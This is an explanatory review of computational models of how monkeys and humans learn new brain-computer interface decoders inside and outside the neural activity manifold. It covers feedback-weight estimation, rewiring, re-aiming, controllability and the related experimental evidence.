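The network first learns to reach with a random decoder, which turns the 800 firing rates into a cursor velocity. A learning rule adjusts the connections over 80 trials until the cursor moves towards each target at a set speed. Feulner and Clopath then run 50 more trials, take the ten leading principal components of the activity as the manifold, and fit a two-stage baseline decoder, B. They perturb it as Sadtler and colleagues did, by shuffling either the components or the units. From 200 random shuffles of each kind, they keep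 the ones whose initial error is closest to the average, so both kinds are about equally disruptive. The connections then adapt over another 80 trials while the new decoder stays fixed.

The simulated outside-manifold decoders are harder to control than the monkeys' decoders, which partly overlapped the manifold. The simulated decoders are almost perpendicular to it, and at first they move the cursor only about a tenth as fast as the original decoder.

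### With an accurate error signal, the difference disappears

The error in the cursor's velocity consists of two numbers, but the learning rule needs an error for each of the 800 units. Feulner and Clopath convert one into the other with a matrix of feedback weights, F:

e = Fε

Here ε is the cursor error and e is the list of unit errors. In the ideal case, F is the pseudoinverse of the decoder, Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹, which gives the smallest change in activity that would correct the cursor. Suppose the decoder weights three neurons by (1, 0, 1)/√2 and its output is too low by 1. The ideal F is (0.71, 0, 0.71), so neurons 1 and 3 should each increase by 0.71 and neuron 2 should stay the same. The learning rule then adjusts each connection according to the receiving unit's error and the activity of the units that send signals to it. The error signal changes the connections but does not drive the units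 directly.

Feulner and Clopath found that, with ideal feedback weights, 20 simulated networks learned within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders equally well. The result held with other learning algorithms and with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The total change in the connections was about the same for both kinds of decoder. After outside-manifold learning, the activity had only partly shifted into the dimensions that the new decoder read, but this was enough for good performance. In these simulations, performance was generally good once the activity's overlap with those dimensions exceeded about 40 percent.

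So recurrent connections don't by themselves prevent a network from leaving its manifold. But the ideal F depends on the new decoder, and the monkeys' only information about that decoder came from what they saw on the screen. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, argue that an animal has no plausible way to estimate a new decoder instantly, so any feedback weights it uses must be imperfect. In their networks, learning works whenever the feedback weights partly match the decoder, and it gets faster as the match improves.

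### When the network has to estimate the error signal

When Feulner and Clopath degraded the ideal signal by adding a moderate amount of random noise to F, the networks learned within-manifold decoders better than outside-manifold ones. The same difference appeared when only some units received an error signal, or when only some connections could change.

Using the old feedback weights after the switch wouldn't explain the monkeys' results. In the three-neuron example, the baseline decoder (1, 1, 0)/√2 has ideal feedback weights of (0.71, 0.71, 0). If the new decoder reads only neuron 3, which is a within-manifold change, correcting with the old weights doesn't move the cursor. With the outside-manifold decoder (1, 0, 1)/√2, the same weights produce half the needed correction. The old weights therefore work no better with within-manifold decoders, at least in this example. The difference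 has to come from how easily the brain can find new weights.

Feulner and Clopath tested a simple way of finding them. They ran the network for 50 trials with the new decoder, without changing any connections, and used linear regression to predict each unit's activity from the cursor's velocity. The regression coefficients became the new F. The estimate was reasonably good for within-manifold decoders, where six trials worked almost as well as 50, but it failed for outside-manifold decoders.

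The three-neuron example shows why. Suppose that a and b in its (a, a, b) patterns vary independently and equally. If the new decoder reads neuron 3 alone, the regression gives (0, 0, 1), which is correct. If it reads (1, 0, 1)/√2, the regression gives (0.71, 0.71, 0.71), although neuron 2 has no effect on the cursor. Neuron 2 has always risen and fallen with neuron 1, so the data can't separate their effects. A correction based on this estimate would still improve cursor control, but only by making all three neurons more active together, a pattern they already produce. With a decoder of (1, −1, 0)/√2, the cursor never moves, so the regression can't estimate any neuron's effect. The simulated outside-manifold decoders were close to this last case.

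When the networks used their estimated feedback weights to change their connections, they improved with within-manifold decoders but not with outside-manifold ones. Their success with within-manifold decoders varied widely and depended on how accurate the estimate was. Feulner and Clopath traced part of this variation to fixing the manifold at ten dimensions. Some networks' activity occupied fewer than ten, so a "within-manifold" decoder could still read dimensions with little activity.

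The model may also explain why gradual training helps. Feulner and Clopath inserted three intermediate decoders between the baseline and the full outside-manifold decoder. At each step they reset the connections to their original values to stop them from growing too large, so the steps could help only by improving the feedback weights. Learning improved greatly when they estimated each new set of feedback weights from a network that had mastered the previous step with ideal feedback. But when the networks learned with estimated weights at every step, each error made the next estimate worse, and the steps no longer helped. The simulated training periods had a fixed length, whereas the monkeys in the multi-day experiments usually moved on only after they were performing well, which may have kept errors from building up in this way.

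The model is consistent with several other findings. Within-manifold learning in the networks looked like reassociation, and stepwise outside-manifold learning added activity both inside and outside the manifold, as it did in the monkeys. However, the model does not reproduce the absence of after-effects, because with poor feedback the networks' activity kept changing without improvement. Feulner and Clopath suggest that another mechanism might stop learning when feedback is unreliable, but their model doesn't include one. They also assume that the brain estimates its feedback weights in a similar way to the model, and show only that a local learning rule could replace the regression.

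### Do outside-manifold decoders require more rewiring?

Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, proposed a different limit on learning, the amount of rewiring it requires. They built networks with a connection matrix W = UVᵀ, the same form as in the networks whose connections produce both a manifold and a flow within it. The columns of V read the factors from the activity, and the columns of U feed them back to the neurons. With three common methods of building such networks, U and V were very similar, so W was approximately UUᵀ.

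If P reorders the factors, U becomes UP and the connection matrix becomes

UP(UP)ᵀ = UPPᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

because undoing a reordering restores the original order. The connections therefore don't need to change. If Q reorders the neurons instead, U becomes QU and the connections become QUUᵀQᵀ, which is generally a different matrix.

For three neurons with factors (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), the connections are as follows:

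| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 | From neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| To neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| To neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the two factors changes none of the nine numbers, but swapping neurons 2 and 3 changes six of them. For example, the connection between neurons 1 and 2 falls from 0.5 to 0, and the one between neurons 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 0.5.

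Simulations with 1,000 spiking neurons agreed with the algebra: the old and new connections were highly correlated after a within-manifold change and almost uncorrelated after an outside-manifold change. Wärnberg and Kumar then built a more realistic network of 5,000 neurons, with sparse connections and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. After an outside-manifold change, its connections were no more similar to the original ones than those of a network built around unrelated factors (P = 0.12). The difference between the two kinds of change shrinks if the network's own connections make the factors oscillate quickly, but the roughly 1 Hz rhythm reported in motor cortex would be slow enough to preserve it.

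The model explains why outside-manifold learning might be hard but is less helpful for explaining how the monkeys learned the within-manifold decoders. Wärnberg and Kumar acknowledge that in their simplest networks, where a within-manifold change needs no new connections, the inputs have to change instead. In the larger network, where each factor had its own dynamics, small changes in the connections were enough to reorder the factors. Wärnberg and Kumar also measured how different the final connections were and assumed that a larger difference takes longer to learn.

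Feulner and Clopath found a more serious problem in how the model represents a new decoder. Wärnberg and Kumar changed U directly, which alters the effective connections before any learning takes place, whereas changing the decoder in the experiment does not itself alter the brain. When Feulner and Clopath rebuilt the model, left U unchanged and trained the network only to produce new outputs, the connections changed little for either kind of decoder. When they used Wärnberg and Kumar's method, they reproduced the original result. Wärnberg and Kumar's calculation also assumes that the whole manifold has to rotate, but the cursor depends on only two dimensions, and a partial shift was enough in Feulner and Clopath's networks. The amount of rewiring may still matter if few connections can change, but the evidence that it explains the 2014 result is weak.

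### Smaller gradients and weaker fluctuations

In gradient-based models, learning is limited by how strongly small changes in the connections affect the cursor. The gradient for each connection is how much the error would change if that connection became slightly stronger. A common learning method changes each connection in proportion to its gradient, so small gradients make learning slow.

To see why gradients might be smaller outside the manifold, consider a linear network that has settled into a steady state, r = Wr + s. A small change in its connections, δW, changes its activity by

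δr = (I − W)⁻¹ δW r

The term δW r is the direct change in activity caused by the changed connections, and (I − W)⁻¹ describes how the rest of the network amplifies it. Suppose that W multiplies activity in one direction inside the manifold by 0.9, and activity in one direction outside it by 0. The network then amplifies a change in the first direction by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and leaves a change in the second as it was. A decoder that reads the first direction therefore has a gradient ten times as large as one that reads the second. Gradient learning would make its connection changes ten times as large, and each unit of change would affect the cursor ten times as much, so the cursor would initially improve a hundred times as fast.

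The same amplification affects how much activity fluctuates when the animal is not doing a task. Kurikawa and Kaneko (2024), in *Fluctuation-learning relationship in neural networks*, use this link to predict learning speed from activity before learning. If the connections are symmetric and the neurons receive independent noise of strength D, the covariance of the fluctuations near a steady state is D(I − W)⁻¹. In the example, the variance is 10D in the first direction and D in the second. An experimenter can therefore estimate the amplification from recordings without knowing the connections.

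Kurikawa and Kaneko then consider a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. In the simplest case, they find that

initial learning speed ∝ |response to the input|² × variance along the target direction

This rule does not scale its changes to the gradient, so the difference in the example is tenfold instead of a hundredfold. For weak inputs, the response also depends on existing fluctuations, and learning speed becomes proportional to the variance along the target times the square of the variance along the input. Simulations with 512 neurons confirmed these relations. The relations also predicted how long learning took to complete, even though the connections had by then changed far more than the derivation assumes.

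Since neurons share little variation outside the manifold, the relation predicts that outside-manifold learning should be slower but still possible. This fits the BCI experiments, in which monkeys learned more slowly outside the manifold but succeeded over several days. The relation should also apply to single decoders, so a monkey should learn faster when the required activity lies along a direction that fluctuates strongly. But the derivation assumes symmetric connections and activity that settles into a steady state, and neither assumption suits a population that runs through fixed sequences during a movement. A symmetric linear network can't produce the circular flow that connections in motor cortex might generate.

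In Feulner and Clopath's simulations, smaller gradients had at most a modest effect. Networks trained by standard gradient descent eventually learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders. Networks trained with a more biologically plausible rule that approximates the gradient were only slightly slower to learn outside-manifold decoders. The main rule in the simulations showed no difference in speed, but it makes unusually large corrections to keep the error small, which might hide a difference.

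*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) builds the limit into the learning rule itself. The rule tracks the main dimensions of a network's activity and restricts learning to them. The networks made larger errors after outside-manifold perturbations, but the design almost guarantees this result. The model also changes the readout while the internal connections stay fixed, so it doesn't represent a monkey adapting to a decoder that the experimenter controls. The restricted rule did make learning faster and less sensitive to noisy teaching signals, which suggests why a brain might have such a limit.

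### How earlier learning shapes later learning

All of these models start with a network that has learned one task, whereas a monkey has spent years moving its body. Chang, Perich and colleagues (2024), in *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation*, trained networks of 300 units to make between one and four reaching movements. They then rotated the output by 10 degrees and trained the networks to correct one movement that all of them had learned. Networks with several movements recovered within 100 training trials, while those with a single movement still had average errors about 20 percent larger.

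A larger repertoire of movements helped the networks only when its organization suited the new task. In one version, the input gave the angle of each target, and the activity for neighbouring targets became similar. These networks could correct a rotation by using patterns intermediate between those for the movements they knew. In another version, each target had an arbitrary cue. These networks were generally slower to correct the rotation, and knowing more movements no longer helped. When Chang and colleagues instead reassigned the cues to different known movements, the networks with arbitrary cues adapted, but those that had learned angles could not, because the activity for neighbouring movements interfered.

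Here, the way past learning has organized activity further limits new learning, which could explain why one decoder inside the manifold is harder to learn than another. Chang and colleagues found some support for this in recordings from monkeys that adapted to a rotation while reaching. The better the organization of a monkey's activity matched the rotation, the faster it adapted. But they didn't compare decoders inside and outside the manifold, and their networks could change their input connections as well as their internal ones.

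### Looking for the learning rule in recordings

Feedback weights matter only if the brain assigns errors to individual neurons. It might instead learn by trial and error, with neurons varying at random and connections changing to favour variations that preceded better results. Portes and colleagues show that such a rule needs no estimate of the decoder. If every neuron varies independently and equally, the changes in the connections follow the true gradient on average. These changes are noisy, however, and with tens of thousands of connections, learning is likely to be slow.

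Trial and error could still favour within-manifold decoders. In Portes and colleagues' equations, the average change depends on the covariance of the random variation as well as on the decoder. If two neurons always vary together, the network can't learn from reward that only one of them should become more active. Such shared variation defines the manifold, so trial and error would mostly explore activity patterns inside it.

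Portes and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two kinds of learning. An experimenter estimates the flow field before and after learning and compares the change with two predictions. One prediction uses the true decoder, as trial-and-error learning should on average, and the other uses an imperfect estimate of the decoder. The method identified the correct learning rule in simulations, but it assumes that only the internal connections change. *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) compares several learning strategies with existing monkey data and finds that a combination fits best, though it leaves some of the change in activity unexplained.

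More direct evidence requires measuring the connections themselves. Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*, draw on experiments that use light to map connections in living brains as animals learn BCI tasks. They attribute the local changes to a rule that approximates the gradient. This supports the idea that local connections change during BCI learning, but a gradient-like rule is compatible with several of the proposed limits on learning. In their review, *Signatures of task learning in neural representations*, Gurnani and Cayco Gajic leave open whether small, coordinated changes within motor cortex contribute to rapid adaptation at all, since altered signals from upstream areas could produce much of the same activity. Modellers have since compared the two possibilities directly.

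## Models in which learning changes the inputs to motor cortex

A simulated network can learn a new decoder while its internal connections stay fixed, as long as its inputs can change. Menéndez, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, give three reasons to think monkeys learn this way. First, motor cortex contains trillions of synapses, and finding better settings for them by trial and error should take far longer than the few hundred trials in which monkeys learn a within-manifold decoder. Second, the repertoire of activity hardly changes over those trials. Third, animals can learn to use a BCI without disturbing the control of their own limbs, although the evidence for this is mixed.

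These arguments rest on plausibility. A model of this kind that learns poorly with the same decoders as the monkeys would be stronger evidence, and two research groups have each built one. Neither group had to add a faulty error signal, whereas Feulner and Clopath did for networks that change their internal connections.

### Re-aiming as a search over a few commands

Menéndez and colleagues model re-aiming, the use of a familiar motor command for a new purpose, as a chain:

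θ → h → r → y

The motor command θ is a short list of numbers called command variables. They might represent the direction and speed of an intended reach or something more abstract, and the model works the same either way. The command sets the firing rates h of 256 upstream neurons, which drive 256 interconnected neurons that represent motor cortex. The list r contains the motor cortex neurons' firing rates after one second of constant input. The decoder turns r into a push on the cursor, y = Br + c, where the constant c centres the output.

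The connections are random and never change. For each target, learning can only replace one command with another, and the best command is the one that minimizes

|y* − y|² + γ × cost(h)

Here y* is the push that the target requires. The cost, weighted by γ, represents the energy that the upstream neurons use and grows with the square of their firing rates. Menéndez and colleagues find the best command by computer search and do not specify how a monkey would find it.

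The penalty on large commands can leave the cursor short of the target when the decoder changes. Suppose that a command of size s pushes the cursor by gs, that the target requires a push of 1, and that the best command minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of γs². The best size is then s = g/(g² + γ). With γ = 0.1 and g = 1, the push is 0.91, close to the target. If a new decoder reads directions in which the network responds weakly, so that g = 0.2, the best push is only 0.29. Without the penalty, a large enough command would reach the target in both cases. Menéndez and colleagues set γ as high as they could while keeping errors small with the baseline decoder, then used the same value for the new decoders.

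### Why two variables are enough inside the manifold

To estimate the intrinsic manifold, Menéndez and colleagues simulated the calibration block in which a monkey watches the cursor move. They set the first two command variables to the cursor's direction and all the others to zero. Eight principal components explained 95 percent of the variance in the resulting activity. They then built 100 decoders of each kind, much as Sadtler and colleagues had done, and let learning adjust only those two variables.

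The errors were consistently lower with the within-manifold decoders. In the plotted example, most pushes reached their targets with a within-manifold decoder, but most fell far short with an outside-manifold one.

The difference comes from what Menéndez and colleagues call the reachable manifold, the set of activity patterns that the available commands can produce within the limit on effort. Two numbers specify each pattern, but the set spans more than two dimensions because the neurons respond nonlinearly. Its three leading dimensions account for about 80 percent of its variance, and the eight dimensions of the intrinsic manifold account for nearly all of it. The commands therefore produce almost no activity in the directions outside the intrinsic manifold that an outside-manifold decoder reads.

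One reviewer, in comments eLife published with the paper, points out that the model's assumptions make this result unsurprising. The same two variables drive both the calibration activity and the learning, so the patterns reachable through learning were bound to lie close to the manifold. The simulation is more useful as an interpretation of the 2014 experiment. If it is right, the manifold reflects what the monkey was doing during calibration, and the wiring of motor cortex may allow many patterns that calibration did not require.

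Another reviewer argues that a simpler feed-forward network, with no connections among the motor cortex neurons, would have illustrated the results just as well. The reviewer also notes that changing the inputs alone had difficulties in supplementary simulations where the network's internal dynamics were low-dimensional. Menéndez and colleagues reply that the recurrent connections turn a constant two-variable command into activity with a realistic number of dimensions. They also found that the type of connectivity strongly affects how many dimensions the reachable manifold has, which a feed-forward network could not have shown.

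### Reaching new patterns with more variables

In the earlier three-neuron example, the neurons only produce patterns of the form (a, a, b). Suppose one command variable sets a and another sets b. A monkey can master a decoder that reads only neuron 3 by changing b, but the decoder (1, −1, 0)/√2 outputs zero for any a and b. Now suppose a third variable, d, raises the activity of neuron 1 and lowers that of neuron 2, and that d stayed at zero during calibration. The patterns become (a + d, a − d, b), and the second decoder's output becomes √2 × d. By changing d, the monkey can produce activity outside its original manifold without changing any connections.

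Menéndez and colleagues call this generalized re-aiming. Errors with outside-manifold decoders fell as they let learning adjust more variables. With 15 to 20 variables, the errors were as low as those with two variables and a within-manifold decoder. In networks with some other patterns of connectivity, fewer than ten variables were enough.

The search becomes much harder with more variables. With ten settings per variable, there are 100 combinations to test for two variables and 10¹⁵ for fifteen. No animal would test every combination, but the comparison suggests why outside-manifold learning takes days and why training in steps helped Oby and colleagues' monkeys. The monkey learns from the calibration block which two variables matter for a within-manifold decoder, but learns little about the others. Menéndez and colleagues therefore predict that monkeys will learn more slowly after a calibration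 task that engages more command variables.

A reviewer suggests that changes in synapses could better explain the slow outside-manifold learning, and objects that the paper never directly compares re-aiming with models of synaptic change. Menéndez and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that a fair comparison would need its own study because such models are numerous and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

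They propose an experiment that could separate the two explanations. In their main network, adding variables stopped enlarging the reachable manifold at about 12 dimensions, because fixed connections limit the activity any input can produce. An experimenter could record a monkey during a wide range of natural behaviour, estimate a manifold that includes all the activity its commands can evoke, and build a decoder outside that manifold. Generalized re-aiming would then fail however long the monkey practised, whereas synaptic changes could reorient the manifold and let the monkey learn. It would be difficult to know whether the recordings had covered every command.

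### A predicted bias in cursor speed

The model also makes a prediction about the decoders that monkeys do learn. A firing rate can rise a long way but can't fall below zero. Suppose a unit averages 5 spikes per interval and can fire anywhere from 0 to 15. If each spike above the average pushes the cursor one step to the right, and each spike below it one step to the left, the monkey can push the cursor 10 steps to the right but only 5 to the left.

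Across a whole population, this limit makes the reachable manifold a cone that widens away from zero activity. Activity can grow most along the cone's average pattern, r̄, which the decoder maps to the direction Br̄. The cursor should therefore move fastest towards targets near Br̄. The simulated pushes were about equally large in all directions with the baseline decoder but uneven with the within-manifold decoders. Over 100 within-manifold decoders and eight targets, the greatest possible progress fell as the angle between the target and Br̄ increased (correlation r = −0.66).

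Menéndez and colleagues tested the prediction on existing recordings from 46 within-manifold sessions with three monkeys. They estimated r̄ from the average activity while the monkeys used the baseline decoder, and measured progress over the 50 consecutive trials with the fastest reaches. The monkeys showed a weaker form of the same bias (r = −0.41, P < 0.001). The angle accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in progress. The P value was calculated as if the 368 combinations of session and target were independent, so it overstates the certainty.

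The prediction could easily have failed, so the result supports the model. But it is mainly evidence that the repertoire stays fixed and has this conical shape. Reassociation would probably produce a similar bias whether or not the brain achieved it by changing upstream commands.

### What looks like learning by single neurons

Some BCI experiments seem to show much finer-grained learning than re-aiming. The experimenter rotates the directions in which some of the recorded neurons push the cursor under a working decoder. The brain could correct the error by changing only those neurons' activity, but it would first have to identify them, which is the credit assignment problem. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, the brain may have to solve some form of this problem to produce activity specific to the neurons that a decoder reads.

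Jarosiewicz and colleagues (2008) rotated the directions that the decoder assigned to half of the units in one set of experiments, and Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied similar rotations over several days. In both studies, the preferred directions of the recorded neurons shifted in the direction of the rotation. The rotated neurons shifted more than the others on average, as if the brain had identified them.

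Menéndez and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that cannot identify neurons. In each of 100 decoders, they rotated a random half of the columns by 75 degrees. When learning adjusted two command variables, the neurons shifted together, with no extra change in the rotated ones, but when it adjusted more, up to six, the rotated neurons shifted more than the rest. If a spare command variable happens to affect the rotated neurons more than the others, using it improves the cursor's path and changes those neurons most.

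In Zhou and colleagues' monkeys, this difference emerged gradually over days of training. Menéndez and colleagues suggest that the animals first removed most of the error by re-aiming with two variables, and could then have used more variables to refine their control. In their model, re-aiming with two variables reduces the squared error to about 0.1, where 1 would mean no push.

The model matches the monkey data only qualitatively. The simulated neurons shifted by 30 to 60 degrees, while the monkeys' neurons shifted by 20 to 40 degrees. In the model, the non-rotated neurons also moved back towards their original preferences as learning used more variables, but Zhou and colleagues saw no such return after the first day. A reviewer advises against reading much into the model's exact numbers, and Menéndez and colleagues agree.

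The same reasoning has been applied to operant conditioning of single neurons. In 1973, Fetz and Baker rewarded monkeys for making one neuron more active while suppressing another. The monkeys often managed it within minutes, and could reverse the pattern when the experimenters swapped the neurons' roles. In 500 random pairs from the simulated network, two command variables were usually enough to make at least one neuron more active than its partner, and in many pairs they could make either neuron the more active one. The command variables failed when the two neurons were so closely correlated that no available command separated them. Similarly, Clancy and colleagues (2014) had found that mice performed worse when the chosen neurons had been strongly correlated beforehand.

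So an animal's control of a chosen neuron isn't good evidence that it can adjust neurons one at a time. But re-aiming doesn't explain everything in these experiments. Clancy and colleagues found that some neurons outside the conditioned groups were active early in learning and silent by the end, which the re-aiming model doesn't reproduce. The model also doesn't explain the memory trace that Losey and colleagues found, unless the upstream neurons also carry information about context or past tasks. Menéndez and colleagues think real learning probably combines re-aiming with slower synaptic changes.

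### A participant who could report her strategy

People, unlike monkeys, can report whether they are re-aiming. In *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019) worked with a woman with tetraplegia who had an electrode array in a region of parietal cortex that is active when she plans hand movements. They asked her to try to move only her right wrist, and to report after each trial which direction she had tried.

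In the first experiment, a single neuron's firing determined whether a trial succeeded. At first, the neuron had to fire more for one of two targets, which it already did when the participant aimed normally, and she succeeded on 89 percent of trials. The researchers then reversed the rule, and she succeeded on 21 percent of trials over two sessions and part of a third. Her success rate rose to 84 percent after she discovered that she could aim at the opposite target.

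Of 91 neighbouring neurons that distinguished between the targets, 80 also reversed their preference. They should have kept their preferences if the participant's brain had changed only the neuron that controlled the interface. This result agrees with her own account. Her case also shows that an obvious re-aiming strategy can take several sessions to find, even for someone who can reason about the task.

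In a second experiment, two neurons controlled the outcome, and the researchers chose a new rule that the participant could satisfy by aiming at a different pair of targets. She succeeded on 78 percent of trials over 15 sessions. In one session, she reported aiming mostly at target 3 when the screen showed target 1, and at target 7 when it showed target 4. The two neurons' activity matched their activity for targets 3 and 7 during calibration.

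The third experiment used a rule that no direction of wrist movement could satisfy for one of the two targets. The participant's success rate for that target fell from 89 percent to 50 percent over six sessions and did not recover within a session of about an hour. In one example session, her best available choice would have given a success rate of about 65 percent. She reported trying several directions without finding one that helped.

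The study by Sakellaridi and colleagues is the clearest evidence that someone facing a new decoder re-aims, but it comes from one person and from parietal rather than motor cortex. She was told to use only her wrist, which made her reports easier to interpret but ruled out the extra commands that generalized re-aiming depends on. Sakellaridi and colleagues acknowledge that she might have solved the supposedly impossible task by attempting to move a finger, arm or foot. Lifting the restriction would be a simple way to test whether her difficulty lay in the neurons or in the range of commands.

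Re-aiming also implies that a new command should affect many neurons besides those the decoder reads. Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, observed this in two monkeys that controlled a cursor in three dimensions. They rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees for 300 trials while recording from primary motor, premotor and parietal cortex. In both frontal and parietal areas, activity followed the monkeys' corrected commands more closely than the rotated movement on the screen, even among neurons that did not drive the cursor. The change was already present while the monkeys planned each movement. However, re-aiming can fully counter a rotation, so this task gave the monkeys no reason to learn any other way.

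### Adding feedback from the cursor

In the main re-aiming simulations, the command stays constant for one second, as though the monkey couldn't see the cursor and correct its course. Gurnani built networks that receive a cue for the target, a signal to start, and continuous feedback on the distance and direction from the cursor to the target. The decoder controls the cursor's velocity, as in the monkey experiments, so success depends on the whole sequence of activity. The feedback arrives instantly, which makes the task easier than it is for an animal, because visual signals take around 60 milliseconds to reach the relevant areas.

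Gurnani first trained all the networks' connections with one decoder, adding small disturbances to the cursor so that the networks would learn to use the feedback. Seven or eight principal components then captured most of the variance in the networks' activity. After switching to a new decoder, Gurnani kept the internal connections fixed and retrained only the weights that carry the target cue and the feedback into the networks. Re-aiming also leaves the connections within the simulated motor cortex unchanged, but it changes the commands sent through fixed input pathways rather than the weights of those pathways.

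The score for each decoder was the fraction of the possible improvement in success rate that the network achieved over 200 trials. The median was 0.9 for 170 within-manifold decoders and 0.4 for 135 outside-manifold decoders. If the success rate had initially fallen to 20 percent, for example, a score of 0.9 would mean it recovered to 92 percent, and a score of 0.4 would mean it recovered to 52 percent.

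Activity stayed largely inside the original manifold with both kinds of decoder, much as it did in the monkeys. Learning was about twice as fast for the typical within-manifold decoder, but some within-manifold decoders took longer to learn than the typical outside-manifold one. Sadtler and colleagues saw similar variation among their within-manifold sessions and could explain little of it.

### What makes a decoder controllable

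Gurnani attributes much of this variation to controllability, meaning how easily inputs can push a network's activity in a given direction. Suppose one unit of input raises factor 1 by one, and at the next time step the network's connections pass half of factor 1 on to factor 2 and nothing to factor 3. Raising factor 2 by one then takes two units of input and an extra time step, and no input of this kind can raise factor 3. A decoder that reads factor 2 will therefore be harder to use than one that reads factor 1, even when both lie fully inside the manifold. Pushing activity against the network's natural flow also takes a larger input, as in the earlier example of reversing a circular path.

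For the simulated networks, Gurnani sampled at least 300 points along the usual paths of activity. At each point, Gurnani calculated the directions in which inputs push the activity immediately and the directions in which the internal connections then carry that push. Inputs could easily control the activity in only a few directions at any point. The within-manifold decoders overlapped with these directions 0.71 times as much as a baseline decoder did, and the outside-manifold decoders 0.29 times as much.

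Gurnani then tried to predict how well networks would learn each decoder. The dynamical model used the decoder's controllability through feedback and how much learning changed the feedback-driven part of the flow. Three competing models used geometric measures. All four also included whether the decoder was within or outside the manifold. The table shows the share of variation that each model explained in data not used to fit it.

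| Measures used | Learning speed | Improvement in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, and change in the feedback-driven flow | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Angle between decoder and manifold, and change in the share of variance inside the manifold | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Angle between new and original decoders, and initial variance along the new decoder | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Angles between the new decoder and two earlier decoders | 0.26 | 0.35 |

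The dynamical model does much better, but it couldn't have forecast all of this before training. An experimenter can calculate controllability in advance but can know the change in the flow only after the network has learned. The figures also include the average difference between the two kinds of decoder, so they are higher than the earlier figures for variation within each kind.

Gurnani screened out decoders that moved the cursor too little or too much. One reviewer was also concerned about the comparison because the variance used for screening might be related to both controllability and learning speed. Gurnani has promised to examine how initial behaviour with each decoder relates to later learning. The other reviewer wanted more analysis of controllability and of the contrast between changing inputs and changing internal connections.

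### Retraining the internal connections instead

When Gurnani fixed the input weights and retrained the internal connections, the networks recovered almost perfectly with both kinds of decoder. Slower learning rates did not bring back the difference between the two. Gurnani repeated the test in networks whose internal connections had a restricted form with only 800 adjustable parameters, close to the 700 in the input weights. These networks also learned both kinds, so the larger number of adjustable parameters in the internal connections does not explain the result.

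Changing the internal connections altered the networks' activity more than learning altered the monkeys'. Gurnani measured the share of variance inside the manifold after within-manifold learning, as a percentage of the original share. At the 75th percentile, it was 94 percent in networks whose inputs changed, 90 percent in the monkeys and 78 percent in networks whose internal connections changed. The networks with retrained internal connections also moved the cursor about equally well towards every target, whereas the monkeys' speed depended on direction. The networks whose inputs changed matched the monkeys less well on another measure, because their variance along the baseline decoder changed by about 40 percent, compared with roughly 5 to 20 percent in the monkeys.

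This is good evidence against one version of learning inside motor cortex, in which every connection changes according to a fairly accurate error signal. It doesn't rule out Feulner and Clopath's version, in which the brain must estimate the error signal and estimates it badly for outside-manifold decoders. Gurnani shows that a limit on the inputs can produce the difference between within-manifold and outside-manifold learning even when learning has accurate information about the new decoder.

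Fast learning doesn't rule out local changes within motor cortex. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice controlled the speed of a moving reward port with one neuron in motor cortex. Their performance improved markedly within the first 40 trials, which typically took about seven minutes, and the study also found small changes in how neurons influenced one another. Controlling one neuron is a much simpler task than learning a new decoder for ninety units, but the result weakens the argument that synaptic learning must be slow.

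### Low variance is not the same as low controllability

In the first set of simulations, outside-manifold decoders read directions that had both little variance and low controllability, so either property could have made the decoders hard to learn. Gurnani separated the two by changing the source of the feedback. A second network, the controller, received the cursor's error and sent its output to the simulated motor cortex through fixed connections. Learning changed the controller and the weights for the target cue. In three versions, the controller could send only four signals, and in the fourth it could send twelve.

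| Controller | Output signals | Within-manifold advantage in overlap with controllable directions | Outside-manifold decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 4 | 0.29 | Learned less well |
| Feed-forward, more adjustable weights | 4 | 0.27 | Learned less well |
| Recurrent | 4 | 0.29 | Learned less well |
| Feed-forward | 12 | 0.12 | Learned about as well |

With the original decoder, all four versions produced similarly low-dimensional activity, and the outside-manifold decoders were about equally misaligned with the manifold. Yet the networks with twelve signals learned both kinds of decoder well, which an experimenter could not have predicted from the manifold alone. Giving a four-signal controller more adjustable weights did not have this effect, so the improvement depended on the number of independent ways the controller could push the network. In these simulations, low controllability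 rather than low variance made the outside-manifold decoders hard to learn.

The result comes from three networks of each design. A reviewer asked whether the dynamical measures still explained which decoders were hard to learn once the controller changed. In new analyses, the measures explained 35 percent of the variation in learning speed with the low-dimensional controllers and 33 percent with the twelve-signal one. Both figures are lower than the original 52 percent, but the relation still holds.

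Gurnani infers that the monkeys' motor cortex receives only low-dimensional input during BCI control. The anatomy of the pathways might limit the input, but Gurnani thinks it more likely that the areas communicate through only a few patterns during the task. So far, the low-dimensional input is only inferred from the learning difficulty it would explain. Experimenters could test for it with two decoders that capture equal variance in neural activity before learning but differ in controllability, estimated from how the monkey's activity responds to feedback. If low variance makes a decoder hard to learn, the monkey should learn both equally well.

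## Do the experiments show that population spaces are causally real?

If controllability limits learning, as it does in Gurnani's simulations, the manifold may only indicate roughly where the limit lies. Some neuroscientists have made stronger claims about the manifold. Sadtler and colleagues wrote that low-dimensional projections of neural data are more than visualization tools, because "they can reveal causal constraints on the activity attainable by networks of neurons". Bayones and colleagues wrote in their review of research on neural populations that the 2014 result "gave the low-dimensional description causal force".

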